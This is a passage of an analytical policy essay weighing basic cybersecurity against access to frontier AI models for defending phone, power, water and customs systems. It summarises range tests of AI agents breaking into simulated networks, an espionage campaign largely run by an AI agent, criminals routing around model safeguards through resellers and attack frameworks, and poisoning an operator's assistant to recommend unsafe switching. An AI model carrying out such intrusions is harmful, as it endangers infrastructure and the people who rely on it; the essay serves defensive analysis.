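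### How the argument works

The argument for putting ordinary security first is that AI multiplies attempts against known weaknesses, and closing those weaknesses stops low-effort attempts, whoever makes them. By this reasoning, an operator gets more protection by spending its next dollar on closing them than on AI models.

A simple example shows the appeal of putting ordinary security first. Suppose that one in fifty attempts to break into a poorly secured waterworks succeeds. With ten attempts a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 18 per cent. If AI raises the number of attempts to a hundred, the chance rises to 87 per cent. If the waterworks then fixes its known weaknesses, so that only one attempt in five hundred succeeds, the chance falls back to 18 per cent, offsetting the tenfold increase in attempts. But at a thousand attempts a year the chance is 86 per cent, almost as high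 as it was with a hundred attempts before the repairs.

The outcomes of real attempts are related, but this calculation treats them as independent. Once a technician has replaced a factory password, every agent that tries the old one fails. Ordinary security therefore works better than the calculation suggests against attackers who repeat the same few techniques, and worse than it suggests against agents that try something different each time.

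### What breach records show

Testing the first two premises requires records of how intruders got in. The largest regular collection is an annual report by Verizon, the American phone company, which draws on thousands of incidents. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In Verizon (2026), 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's share as 20 per cent and says exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years. Stolen credentials were the first step in 13 per cent of breaches but played some part in 39 per cent, according to Passwork, which sells password software.

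These figures don't quite prove that most intrusions use the familiar weaknesses. If all the percentages describe the same set of breaches, between 44 and 70 per cent involved a stolen credential or began with an exploited flaw, depending on how often the two occurred together. An exploited flaw also supports the argument only if a patch was available. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* offers some support on this point, reporting that Verizon attributes the rise more to organisations falling behind with patches than to attackers using AI.

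Verizon's data cover every industry and end about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, next year's edition will be the first to cover a period when attackers could download strong open-weight models. A rise in break-ins through known flaws would support the first premise, but a rise in zero-days would count against the whole argument.

There is less evidence for infrastructure alone. Horne's 75 per cent is the share of incidents that the NCSC links to states, whatever method they used. Individual cases mostly fit the argument. In May 2021 a ransomware gang broke into Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US east coast. The gang used a leaked password for an old remote-access account that had no second login step. The company shut the pipeline for about six days. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took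 over a pump controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable from the internet and still had its factory password.

Known cases probably overstate the share of simple break-ins. If an intruder logs in with a factory password and stops a pump, the cause is easy to find, but an attack that uses a zero-day and erases the logs may never be counted. At the second Polish heating plant, erased logs nearly hid how the intruder got in.

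The second premise depends on whether organisations that fix the basics suffer fewer attacks. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government wrote that most successful attacks exploit outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. It added that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers the most common attacks, are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident. But careful companies are more likely to seek the certificate, so it may not account for all of the difference. A fairer comparison would look at incidents before and after certification among suppliers that got certified only because a government contract required it.

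The third premise depends on how many break-ins a given sum prevents when an operator spends it in different ways, which almost nobody has measured. Woodward and Rogoyski cite contrary evidence from IBM, which found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. But IBM sells such tools, and its 2024 study covers organisations that could already afford them, using products older than today's frontier models.

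Suppose, as a rough example, that a small country has 200 critical operators, each with 100 employees who can change important systems. Buying each of these employees two physical login keys, at about $30 a key, would cost about $1.2 million, less than the lowest estimate for 64 accelerators. The labour would cost more than the keys, and some old equipment would not accept them. But the keys would block a route that appears to play a part in more than a third of breaches, based on Verizon's figures.

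The return on basic repairs also falls as an operator completes them. If a waterworks still uses factory passwords, the first $10,000 it spends on basic repairs may improve its security more than any later $10,000. A bank that has already made the cheap repairs may gain more from an AI model than from further repairs. A defence trial on copies of a phone network could compare the two by giving some teams a model and others extra engineers' time.

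### When zero-days become cheap

Even a well-kept network contains flaws that nobody has found yet. Keeping up with patches used to be enough against most attackers because finding such a flaw, known as a zero-day, took skilled people months. Only the richest attackers had zero-days, and they used them sparingly. If an AI agent can find one overnight, a well-kept network is exposed to much the same attackers as a neglected one.

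There is good evidence that finding flaws and building exploits is getting easier. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time for both from months to hours. Witts mentions a first attack campaign that used a zero-day developed with AI. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that AI does not yet get attackers into systems where security practice is sound.

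States already use zero-days against infrastructure. Horne's clearest example of an adversary preparing for a future conflict was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American critical infrastructure networks. US agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had stayed in some of those networks for at least five years. It entered through flaws in internet-facing equipment, some of them zero-days, and then mostly used administrators' passwords to move around.

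Ordinary security still helps against zero-days, mainly because a zero-day usually gets an intruder into only one machine. The intruder then has to find passwords, reach other machines and learn how the physical equipment works. An operator can make each of those steps harder without knowing which flaw let the intruder in. In its guidance on frontier AI, New Zealand's NCSC (2026) calls effective security controls the best defence as new vulnerabilities emerge, and recommends ways to detect and contain intruders. An operator can also take equipment off the internet so that outsiders cannot reach its flaws, known or unknown.

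The reply has limits because some equipment has to face the internet, including the firewalls and remote-access gateways that operators rely on to keep their networks separate. A zero-day in one of those lets an attacker in and disables a defence at the same time, and a persistent agent might find another flaw for each barrier that follows. The zero-day objection therefore defeats a basics-first policy that stops at patching. It is weaker against one that also limits what an intruder can reach and keeps backups for when those limits fail. Horne argues that inevitable breaches need not have catastrophic consequences, according to Professional Security.

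He also told the RUSI audience that an operator's safety depends on how its capability compares with its opponent's, not on whether it is as careful as its competitors. A certificate designed to protect against common attacks is a reasonable start for a small water company, but it sets too low a bar for a phone company whose network the Chinese state wants to break into.

### Decades of ignored advice

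Experts were telling people to change factory passwords before the web existed, and many operators still don't. Horne conceded in his first major speech as head of the agency that organisations needed to put its advice into practice "much more across the board" (NCSC). The head of CyberSmart, a company that sells certification, says awareness of Cyber Essentials remains low after more than ten years (IT Security Guru, 2026). Verizon's data suggest that patching got worse in the year before Mythos. The basics-first view will prevent very few break-ins if it only produces more advice.

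One reply is that governments can do more than advise. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would compel operators of essential services to improve their security. Financial liability can also push companies to improve, as it did with payment cards, which Horne offered as an example of sustained security. Card companies persuaded shops and banks to adopt chips partly by making whichever side had not upgraded pay for certain frauds. An electricity company that had to compensate customers for an outage caused by an unchanged factory password would have a similar reason to change it. A public waterworks with no spare revenue would instead need a grant or someone to do the work for it.

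Operators that neglect their passwords are also unlikely to make good use of a frontier model. A model can list a waterworks' weaknesses in an afternoon, but if the plant's two technicians had no time to fix the weaknesses listed last year, they will not have time to fix these. Models would overcome this shortage of staff time only if they also made the repairs, and few operators would let an agent change a live control system unsupervised.

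### Institutions that can act on what they learn

Whole governments face the same difficulty. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) treats models such as Mythos as a question of institutional capacity as well as access. A state that gains access to a model, or buys the computers to run one, still needs institutions able to use it.

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a national customs platform. The ministry needs someone who can tell whether the flaw is real, and a contract that obliges the company that built the platform to fix it. It also needs a copy of the system for testing the fix, and an official with the authority to close the platform for a night even if importers object. If any of these is missing, the flaw remains unfixed, and the ministry holds a written description of it that an attacker could steal.

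Even rich governments struggle to manage security flaws. After piloting frontier models in government cyber defence, the UK government concluded that sorting, reviewing and patching flaws had to fit together without overwhelming processes designed around people. Poorer countries can find this much harder. *The Leapfrog Myth*, a July 2026 article from Wits University in South Africa, describes rapid digitisation in Africa colliding with "severe institutional decay" and public management that is still analogue. Governments there are connecting more services to networks that they may not have the staff to defend.

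Weak institutions are a problem for the basics-first view as well. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) warns that outsiders may urge poorer countries to adopt best-practice rules designed for stronger institutions. Advice to patch quickly assumes that an operator has a list of its equipment, a supplier that still provides support and staff who can test an update. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on Rebecca Slayton's 2017 argument that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation. By that argument, hiring and keeping ten good engineers at a national agency may come before both patching and access to a frontier model, because it makes both useful.

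A guest commentary for RUSI takes the opposing view that human experts cannot simply substitute for the new models, so access to them will become part of the minimum defence. That is probably true for finding unknown flaws in large programs, because no ministry could hire enough people to match a model. But an ordinary technician could have removed the weaknesses that let intruders into Colonial Pipeline and Aliquippa, so the argument is much weaker for flaws of that kind.

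A government can decide case by case by checking what each operator did about the last list of security flaws it received. An operator that has fixed nearly all of them has reason to want a better model to look for more. If most are still unfixed, the operator needs engineers, replacement equipment or a regulator with the power to fine it.

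## What AI agents can do against these networks

Once an operator has fixed its known weaknesses, how much it should spend on guarding against undiscovered flaws depends on how good AI agents are at attacking. The views described so far differ on this. Changing passwords and patching promptly will stop nearly all attacks by agents that only repeat familiar techniques faster. But if agents can work out their own way into a well-maintained network, its defenders need comparable tools, and a country that can lose access to its models overnight is seriously exposed to attack.

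### How testers score an attack

A cyber range is a set of virtual computers that imitates one organisation's network. Testers give an AI agent a machine on or beside that network, the usual hacking tools and a goal. The model generates a command, the software around it runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to produce the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its token budget.

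*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring of The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which Kimi K3 reached step 17. The goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and a run may use up to 100 million tokens. An attack this long produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software condenses the earlier text during the run.

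Testers usually report the average number of steps an agent completes and the number of attacks it finishes. The number of finished attacks matters more to a victim. An agent that stops at step 16 may have mapped the network and collected some passwords, but it has not reached the database, so the attacker using it gains little unless a person can complete the remaining steps.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures that the NCSC published in March 2026. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated company attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. The older model had made almost no progress, while the newer one completed a little over half of the attack. No public model finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code,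 and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy, so defenders could have spotted them fairly easily.

### From half an attack to a hardened network

Weeks later, in April, the restricted model Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks in a separate set of short hacking exercises. No model had solved any of these expert-level tasks before April 2025.

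AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range imitating an industrial plant, which no model had completed before.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
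|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company with no active defences | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial plant with no active defences | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
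| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The last three rows matter most for the dispute. They come from a test that AISI published on 1 December, using a range called Zero Energy. The designers of the older ranges had planted a route to the goal, so there was always one for an agent to find. AISI built Zero Energy without planting one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for offices, administrators and the laboratory. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, the computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design.

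The agents started without an account and had to take control of the research section. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, much longer than the five in the headline. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen behaviour like this on its earlier ranges.

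This result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only multiplies attempts against known weaknesses, because the network had no factory passwords and its designers had tried to leave no way in. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also harder to attribute to luck than three in ten, since a true success rate below about 74 per cent would make twelve in twelve unlikely.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) attaches several cautions to its results. No human or AI was monitoring the alarms. One Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well on this kind of virtual machine, and the software lacked fixes issued from September onwards. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud login service, which most organisations now rely on. The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

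AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This made the test easier than AISI intended, but real networks contain mistakes of this sort, as the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant showed.

The NCSC writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". For now, an attacker who wants to use either Astra model has to get past OpenAI's safeguards. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber skills, the gap AISI estimated in July, one of them could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

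That estimate assumes a steady pace, and the pace has been hard to measure. AISI tracks the length of cyber task that a model can complete four times out of five, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is less than threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then proved too capable for the test to measure well. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI deliberately keeps the token budget low. A curve fitted to so few models and so few long tasks is a weak basis for predicting next year, but the error would have to be large for the answer to be years rather than months.

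Some people argued that the alarm over Mythos was overdone because GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public, did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) includes this argument in its June review of the public evidence. GPT-5.5 did match the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. This weakens Anthropic's case that it had something unique, but it gives phone companies no reason to worry less, because it means that more than one developer could build such a model.

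### Phone networks

A phone company's office network resembles these ranges, with Windows computers, passwords and databases, but its telecom core runs specialised software that uses protocols few security engineers know. An agent that can take over an office network might make no progress against the core.

In *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested AI agents on this software. They began with 22 security flaws that users had reported in two open-source cores, Open5GS and free5GC. They traced each flaw to its cause with the help of a language model, and found that all 22 arose because parts of a core trust what other parts send them. In 12 cases the software accepted a malformed message. In eight it accepted a well-formed message that was invalid at that moment, and in two it allocated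 memory or other resources without checking that any were left.

The researchers turned these causes into general patterns and built a system of cooperating agents, iFinder, to look for new examples:

1. A discovery agent searches the code for places that match a pattern, then works backwards to where the message entered, looking for the missing check.
2. A vetting agent consults the official standards for mobile networks to learn which messages should have come earlier, because the software may have done the check then. This step cut false alarms from 62 to 19.
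3. An exploitation agent writes a trial attack, runs it on a simulated network, reads the logs and corrects its attempt up to five times.

The system rediscovered 15 of the 22 known flaws, with 12 false alarms. Given the patterns and a single prompt, the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, found eight flaws and raised 56 false alarms. Without the patterns, it produced nothing usable. Much of the system's success in this study therefore came from the design of the search, which was done by people who knew mobile networks well. Once built, though, the system needed only about twelve minutes and ten million tokens for each core.

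iFinder then found 84 previously unreported flaws in seven open-source cores, five for 5G and two for 4G. The developers confirmed 83, and 81 received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. By publication, the developers had patched 58, but three of the seven projects had not fixed any.

Most large operators buy their cores from companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, whose code outsiders can't read. Lin and colleagues therefore also tried the attacks on two commercial 5G cores, where three of the 84 flaws worked. Many of the others concerned 4G and could not have applied. Two of the three could interrupt service on one of the products. The third affected both products and let an attacker divert a subscriber's outgoing traffic. One vendor has fixed this flaw, and the other, which the researchers describe as a major 5G carrier, was still working on it. An attacker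 can evidently find a flaw in open-source code and then use it against a commercial product whose code is secret.

An attacker must first be able to send messages to the inside of the core. Operators used to keep those connections physically separate, but many now run their cores on cloud servers, where one wrong setting can expose them to the internet. The researchers also considered an attacker with an ordinary phone and a valid SIM card, and found that route feasible against five of the seven open-source cores. They worked in laboratories and did not survey live networks, so it is not known how many operators an outsider could reach by either route.

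Engineers made the same mistake here as in SS7 by assuming that everyone inside the network was honest. An operator in a dependent state can't rewrite its vendor's code, but it can check, without a frontier model, which internal connections in its core network an outsider can reach.

### Power and water

Cooling Tower is the closest thing in AISI's tests to an attack on a power station or a waterworks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections with ordinary computers and never reached the industrial part, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at operational technology. The later version succeeded three times, which shows at least that an agent can get through both the ordinary computers and the industrial part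 of a small, undefended plant.

Much of an attack on a plant is the same as an attack on an office. Thapa and colleagues list what frontier AI offers an attacker: reconnaissance, deceiving staff, adapting malicious code, writing exploits and coordinating an attack over many stages. A hacker needs nearly all of this to get from an employee's email to the edge of a control network, and very little of it depends on the type of site. Default passwords and open remote access also look alike everywhere.

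The last stage of an attack is different because, to do planned damage, an intruder has to know which pump feeds which reservoir, what readings the operators consider normal, and which protective devices will activate. Two waterworks with the same controllers may use them differently. In Poland, the attackers spent eleven days looking around the smaller heating plant and still missed some of its machinery.

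I think an attacker's need for site-specific knowledge protects a plant less against an AI agent than against a person. Agents are good at reading, and much of that knowledge is in manuals, maintenance tickets and diagrams on the office network.

 

An agent can read thousands of such pages in the time a person takes to read a few. Operators are also starting to collect these documents for their own AI assistants. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker who corrupted one of those sources could lead the assistant to recommend an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator might accept it because it looks like normal procedure. The attacker would be using the site's own knowledge without having to learn it.

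*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to piece together the steps of an attack. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 18 to 32 per cent of the time. The best non-American open-weight model succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts, and the best American one in 5 per cent.

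These were plans on paper, and Frenos supplied the site details that a real intruder would have to find. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison or learn whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused the task. Its software for guiding the models was simple, though, and co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software would have raised the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes similar work in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

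The American consultancy Booz Allen had AI models carry out attacks, not just plan them, in its isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They moved physical equipment, and they changed their approach when blocked. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services and gain from alarming results, but their findings agree with those from Cooling Tower. Given these results, an operator cannot safely rely on the unfamiliarity of its equipment for protection.

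Causing a long blackout is harder than moving a piece of equipment, because the attacker must also defeat the protective devices and keep operators from restoring service by hand. None of these tests measured whether an agent could do that. But an agent can do harm even if its attack fails. While a hundred failed attempts are a nuisance in an office, industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so a single failed attempt might stop the pumps at an old treatment plant that the attacker never learned to control.

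### Ports and customs

There is much less evidence on logistics. AISI's ranges simulate companies and an industrial plant. None of those described here includes a terminal operating system, a truck-booking service or a customs platform, so any estimate for a port has to be based on results from other kinds of network.

Test results from office networks probably carry over better to ports than to power stations. Maersk and Costa Rica's finance ministry lost ordinary servers and databases, and that was enough to stop cargo. An agent that can take over a simulated company's network has most of the skills needed to cause the same kind of disruption, which doesn't require knowing how cranes work.

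It is harder to judge how well an agent could attack software written for a single country. Lin and colleagues could read the code of the open-source phone cores, but outsiders can't read the code of these systems, so an agent would have to probe the running system and might set off alarms. However, few experts have looked for flaws in such software, so more flaws may remain. A government could test its customs platform fairly cheaply by copying it onto isolated servers, filling the copy with invented declarations and letting an agent attack it from a single broker's account.

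### Attacks outside the laboratory

The first documented attack in which an AI agent carried out most of the operation is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. The campaign targeted technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government bodies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity, while people stepped in only at a few decision points.

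Analysts who studied the case noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The attackers' advance was running so much at once. The agent's made-up findings were a bigger handicap than they would be in a test, because an invented password that would simply fail on a test range can waste a day or alert the victim in a real operation.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, recounts how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The same models can carry out far harder attacks in simulated networks, but they don't need to find new flaws if exposed login details still work.

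For months, real attacks lagged behind the test results. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but by late September observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November Richard Horne of the NCSC warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Even then, experts had not seen attackers exploit flaws nearly as fast as companies were finding them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

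Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise to attackers adopting frameworks that steer a model through a break-in, which their makers had designed for authorised mock attacks. Attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

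None of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The autumn's attacks therefore support the case for ordinary security, but the Zero Energy result weakened it in the same weeks. The most likely explanation is that criminals can't yet use the most capable models. They are using cheap models on easy targets, while only a few closed models can break into a well-secured network, and those models have safeguards against such use.

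American phone companies describe the same pattern. Sabin (2026) interviewed security chiefs at AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile, the network operator Lumen and the equipment maker Ericsson in December for *America's telecom giants are holding off AI hackers — for now*. Comcast's staff searched for a possible intruder once or twice a day before September, but 13 times on one day in November. T-Mobile was seeing more activity from unskilled hackers with powerful AI tools. Yet AT&T and Comcast had seen no matching rise in successful intrusions, and stronger login protections were still working. Ericsson's product security chief had heard of relatively few autonomous attacks on mobile networks.

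Newly found flaws have strained these companies more than intruders have. Two years ago, T-Mobile called together teams from across the company about once a year to deal with an urgent flaw, and it now does so once or twice a month. It is installing security fixes even during the holiday season, when it normally freezes changes to avoid outages. Its researchers have found ways to exploit weaknesses that were not practical to exploit before.

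These accounts are encouraging, but the security chiefs can only count the intrusions they have noticed. Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American phone companies before the public heard of it. The chiefs also work for some of the richest operators in the world, which had two years to tighten their defences after Salt Typhoon. A phone company in Ghana faces the same frameworks and open-weight models with far fewer people to investigate 13 alarms in a day.

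### Why the field can differ from the range

Agents look more capable on a range than they would be in a real attack. No one is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Testers remove the safeguards and often start the agent inside the network. A real intruder has to get in first, stay unnoticed and avoid breaking what it wants to steal or control. The NCSC said in March that agents were noisy, which doesn't affect their scores but can end a real attack.

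The length of an attack also matters, because a company with a night shift has a good chance of noticing one that takes 15 hours. But at a waterworks whose two technicians go home at 5 p.m., an agent starting then and working at the median speed of GPT-6.2 Astra would finish before 8:30 the next morning.

Other features of the tests limit the agent's performance. AISI uses fairly simple software around the model and stops each run at a fixed budget. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached that limit. AISI did not measure how much better an agent performs when a skilled person directs it, which is how a state would use one. Zero Energy had none of the forgotten servers and old accounts that make real networks easier to enter.

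An attacker can also profit from an agent that usually fails. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents make tailored attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of small organisations.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a gang demands $50,000 from each small utility it breaks into, and one victim in ten pays. A successful break-in is then worth $5,000 on average. If two skilled hackers cost $5,000 for a week's work on one utility, the gang breaks even only if they succeed every time. With an agent at $168 an attempt, it breaks even if about one attempt in thirty succeeds. The gang might well run the agent against every small utility it can find, though it would never have sent hackers after them.

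This reasoning fits criminals better than states. An intelligence service that wants access to a particular phone company can't make up for a failure there by breaking into another business, and repeated failures may warn the target. Reliability matters more than price to a state, so the Zero Energy result is more relevant than token costs when assessing the threat from Salt Typhoon's successors.

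Defenders could automate too, but they are behind. Noopur Davis, Comcast's security chief, told Sabin that reliable automated response might be a year away. Operators also risk more than attackers when an agent makes a mistake, because it may cut off customers rather than just waste one attempt.

### Evidence that would settle it

The simplest improvement would be to run Zero Energy again with security staff on duty. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Testers could give the same network a small security team on some runs and a large one on others, and record how often each team noticed the agent and how far it had got by then. If a team of three usually stops GPT-6.2 Astra within a few hours, a dependent state should hire security staff before it worries about models. If even a large team misses it, ordinary security will not be enough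 once open-weight models catch up.

For industrial sites, an experiment would have to separate general hacking skill from knowledge of the plant. An evaluator could build a copy of a real waterworks and have computer technicians with no industrial experience attack it, some with an AI agent and some without. Engineers who know such plants would attack it without AI. If the technicians with an agent do about as much simulated damage as the engineers, the need for plant knowledge no longer offers much protection. The evaluator should also count accidental stoppages, because a careless gang is most likely to cause that kind of harm.

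Better incident records would show whether attackers are getting the same results outside the laboratory. A regulator could require each operator to report how an intruder got in, whether a fix had been available, and any evidence of an agent, such as many different attempts within minutes. Operators would also need to report failed attempts, because a rise in break-ins could come from more attempts or from a higher success rate, and the two call for different remedies. As long as agents depend on old weaknesses, most victims should be operators that had not fixed them. A run of break-ins at operators with a good record of fixing known weaknesses would mean that attackers outside the laboratory can now do what the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

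## Whether fixes made elsewhere protect a country without access

People abroad write the fixes for most of the software in a dependent state, and some of them have AI models that the state's own agencies may be unable to use. Microsoft and the Linux maintainers publish each fix for everyone on the same day, so defenders of restricted access argue that this difference hardly matters. But a country without access can still be worse off before that day, when only a few people know of the flaw, and after it, when its operators have to install the fix before attackers work out what it repaired.

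### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a router's software and reports it privately to the maker, which confirms it and writes a patch. Both agree to keep the flaw secret until a set date, an arrangement called an embargo, though the maker may tell a few large customers early so they can prepare. On that date, the maker publishes the patch with a notice describing the flaw. Every operator then has to see the notice, find out whether it owns the router, test the patch and install it.

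A country without access is at a disadvantage early on because it can't use the best models to search software that only its own ministries run, and its operators rarely belong to the small group told of a flaw during an embargo. Some governments make sure they learn of new flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how China channels newly found flaws to the state, which either reports them to the software's makers or keeps them for its own hackers.

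A patch works equally well wherever it is installed, but publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what changed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that AI will greatly shorten this work and open it to less skilled people. Anthropic's test in June, in which Mythos turned a public Windows flaw into an exploit in 31 minutes, supports this argument.

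IAPS reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure may exaggerate the change. The data cover only exploited flaws, and if the analysts grouped them by date of disclosure, a flaw disclosed in March 2026 could not yet show a delay of two years.

Even 23 days is too fast for most plants. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations by the security company TXOne Networks, in which only 15 per cent patched their OT monthly or more often. In most sectors the usual interval was a quarter or longer. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared stopping their operations. Offices aren't much quicker. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within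 two weeks.

A prompt warning doesn't guarantee a complete repair. In March 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, to a flaw in a web component. A patch was already available, and staff applied it within days but missed one old application. Intruders began their attack through that application on 13 May, and the company took 76 days to notice. The intruders stole records on about 148 million Americans. According to Murphy and Stone, Equifax had been told in an audit years earlier to draw up an accurate inventory of its systems.

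### Software with and without a foreign maker

A browser updates itself, so a customs clerk in San José gets Mozilla's fixes without knowing about them. Cloud services work much the same way. Routers and servers get patches too, but an engineer has to install them. For telecom cores and pump controllers, the operator also needs a manufacturer that still supports the model, looks for flaws in it and writes patches for it.

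Most makers of industrial control equipment were outside Project Glasswing in April. IAPS noted that the programme appeared to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose equipment controls power stations and waterworks around the world. The June expansion added some organisations in these fields.

Indian phone companies depend on foreign makers in this way. Telecom Live's *Telcos step up vendor checks as Anthropic's 'Mythos' flags new cyber risks* reported that Randeep Sekhon, Bharti Airtel's chief technology officer, was discussing with suppliers what needed fixing. Airtel buys much of its mobile network from Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. In May 2026 neither was a known user of Mythos, which then had only one known user outside the United States. Both suppliers therefore probably lacked the best tool for finding what needed fixing.

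Access has improved since then. Sweden and India were among the countries that reportedly joined in June, but Finland was not on the published list, and a country's place may have gone to a bank rather than an equipment maker. Since October, any supplier has been able to apply for Mythos 5.2. In this case, Airtel benefits more from its suppliers' access than from its own, because the suppliers have the source code and can issue patches. But suppliers that find more flaws will also send more patches, which Airtel's engineers have to install on a live network.

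A customs platform that one government commissioned gets no fixes from abroad unless that government pays someone to look for flaws. If a ministry has altered an open-source program, the standard patch may no longer fit. Many plants also run old equipment whose makers have stopped issuing patches, and a fix made elsewhere can put that equipment at greater risk. If an abandoned controller shares a component with a product that is still supported, attackers can study the product's patch to learn how to break into the controller.

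### Notice and speed compared

Two imaginary countries can show how much early notice is worth. Their phone operators use the same router. Operators in Country A get the patch 14 days before the public does, and they patch every month. Operators in Country B get it on publication day and patch every quarter. Take the worst case, in which the patch comes out just after a maintenance round, so that without early notice it would take A 30 days to install and B 90. Attackers have a working exploit one day after publication, close to the 20 hours that IAPS reports. If early notice moves the whole job forward, then:

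Days exposed = patch gap without early notice − days of early notice − days until attackers have an exploit

The result can't fall below zero.

| Case | Early notice | Patch gap without early notice | Days exposed |
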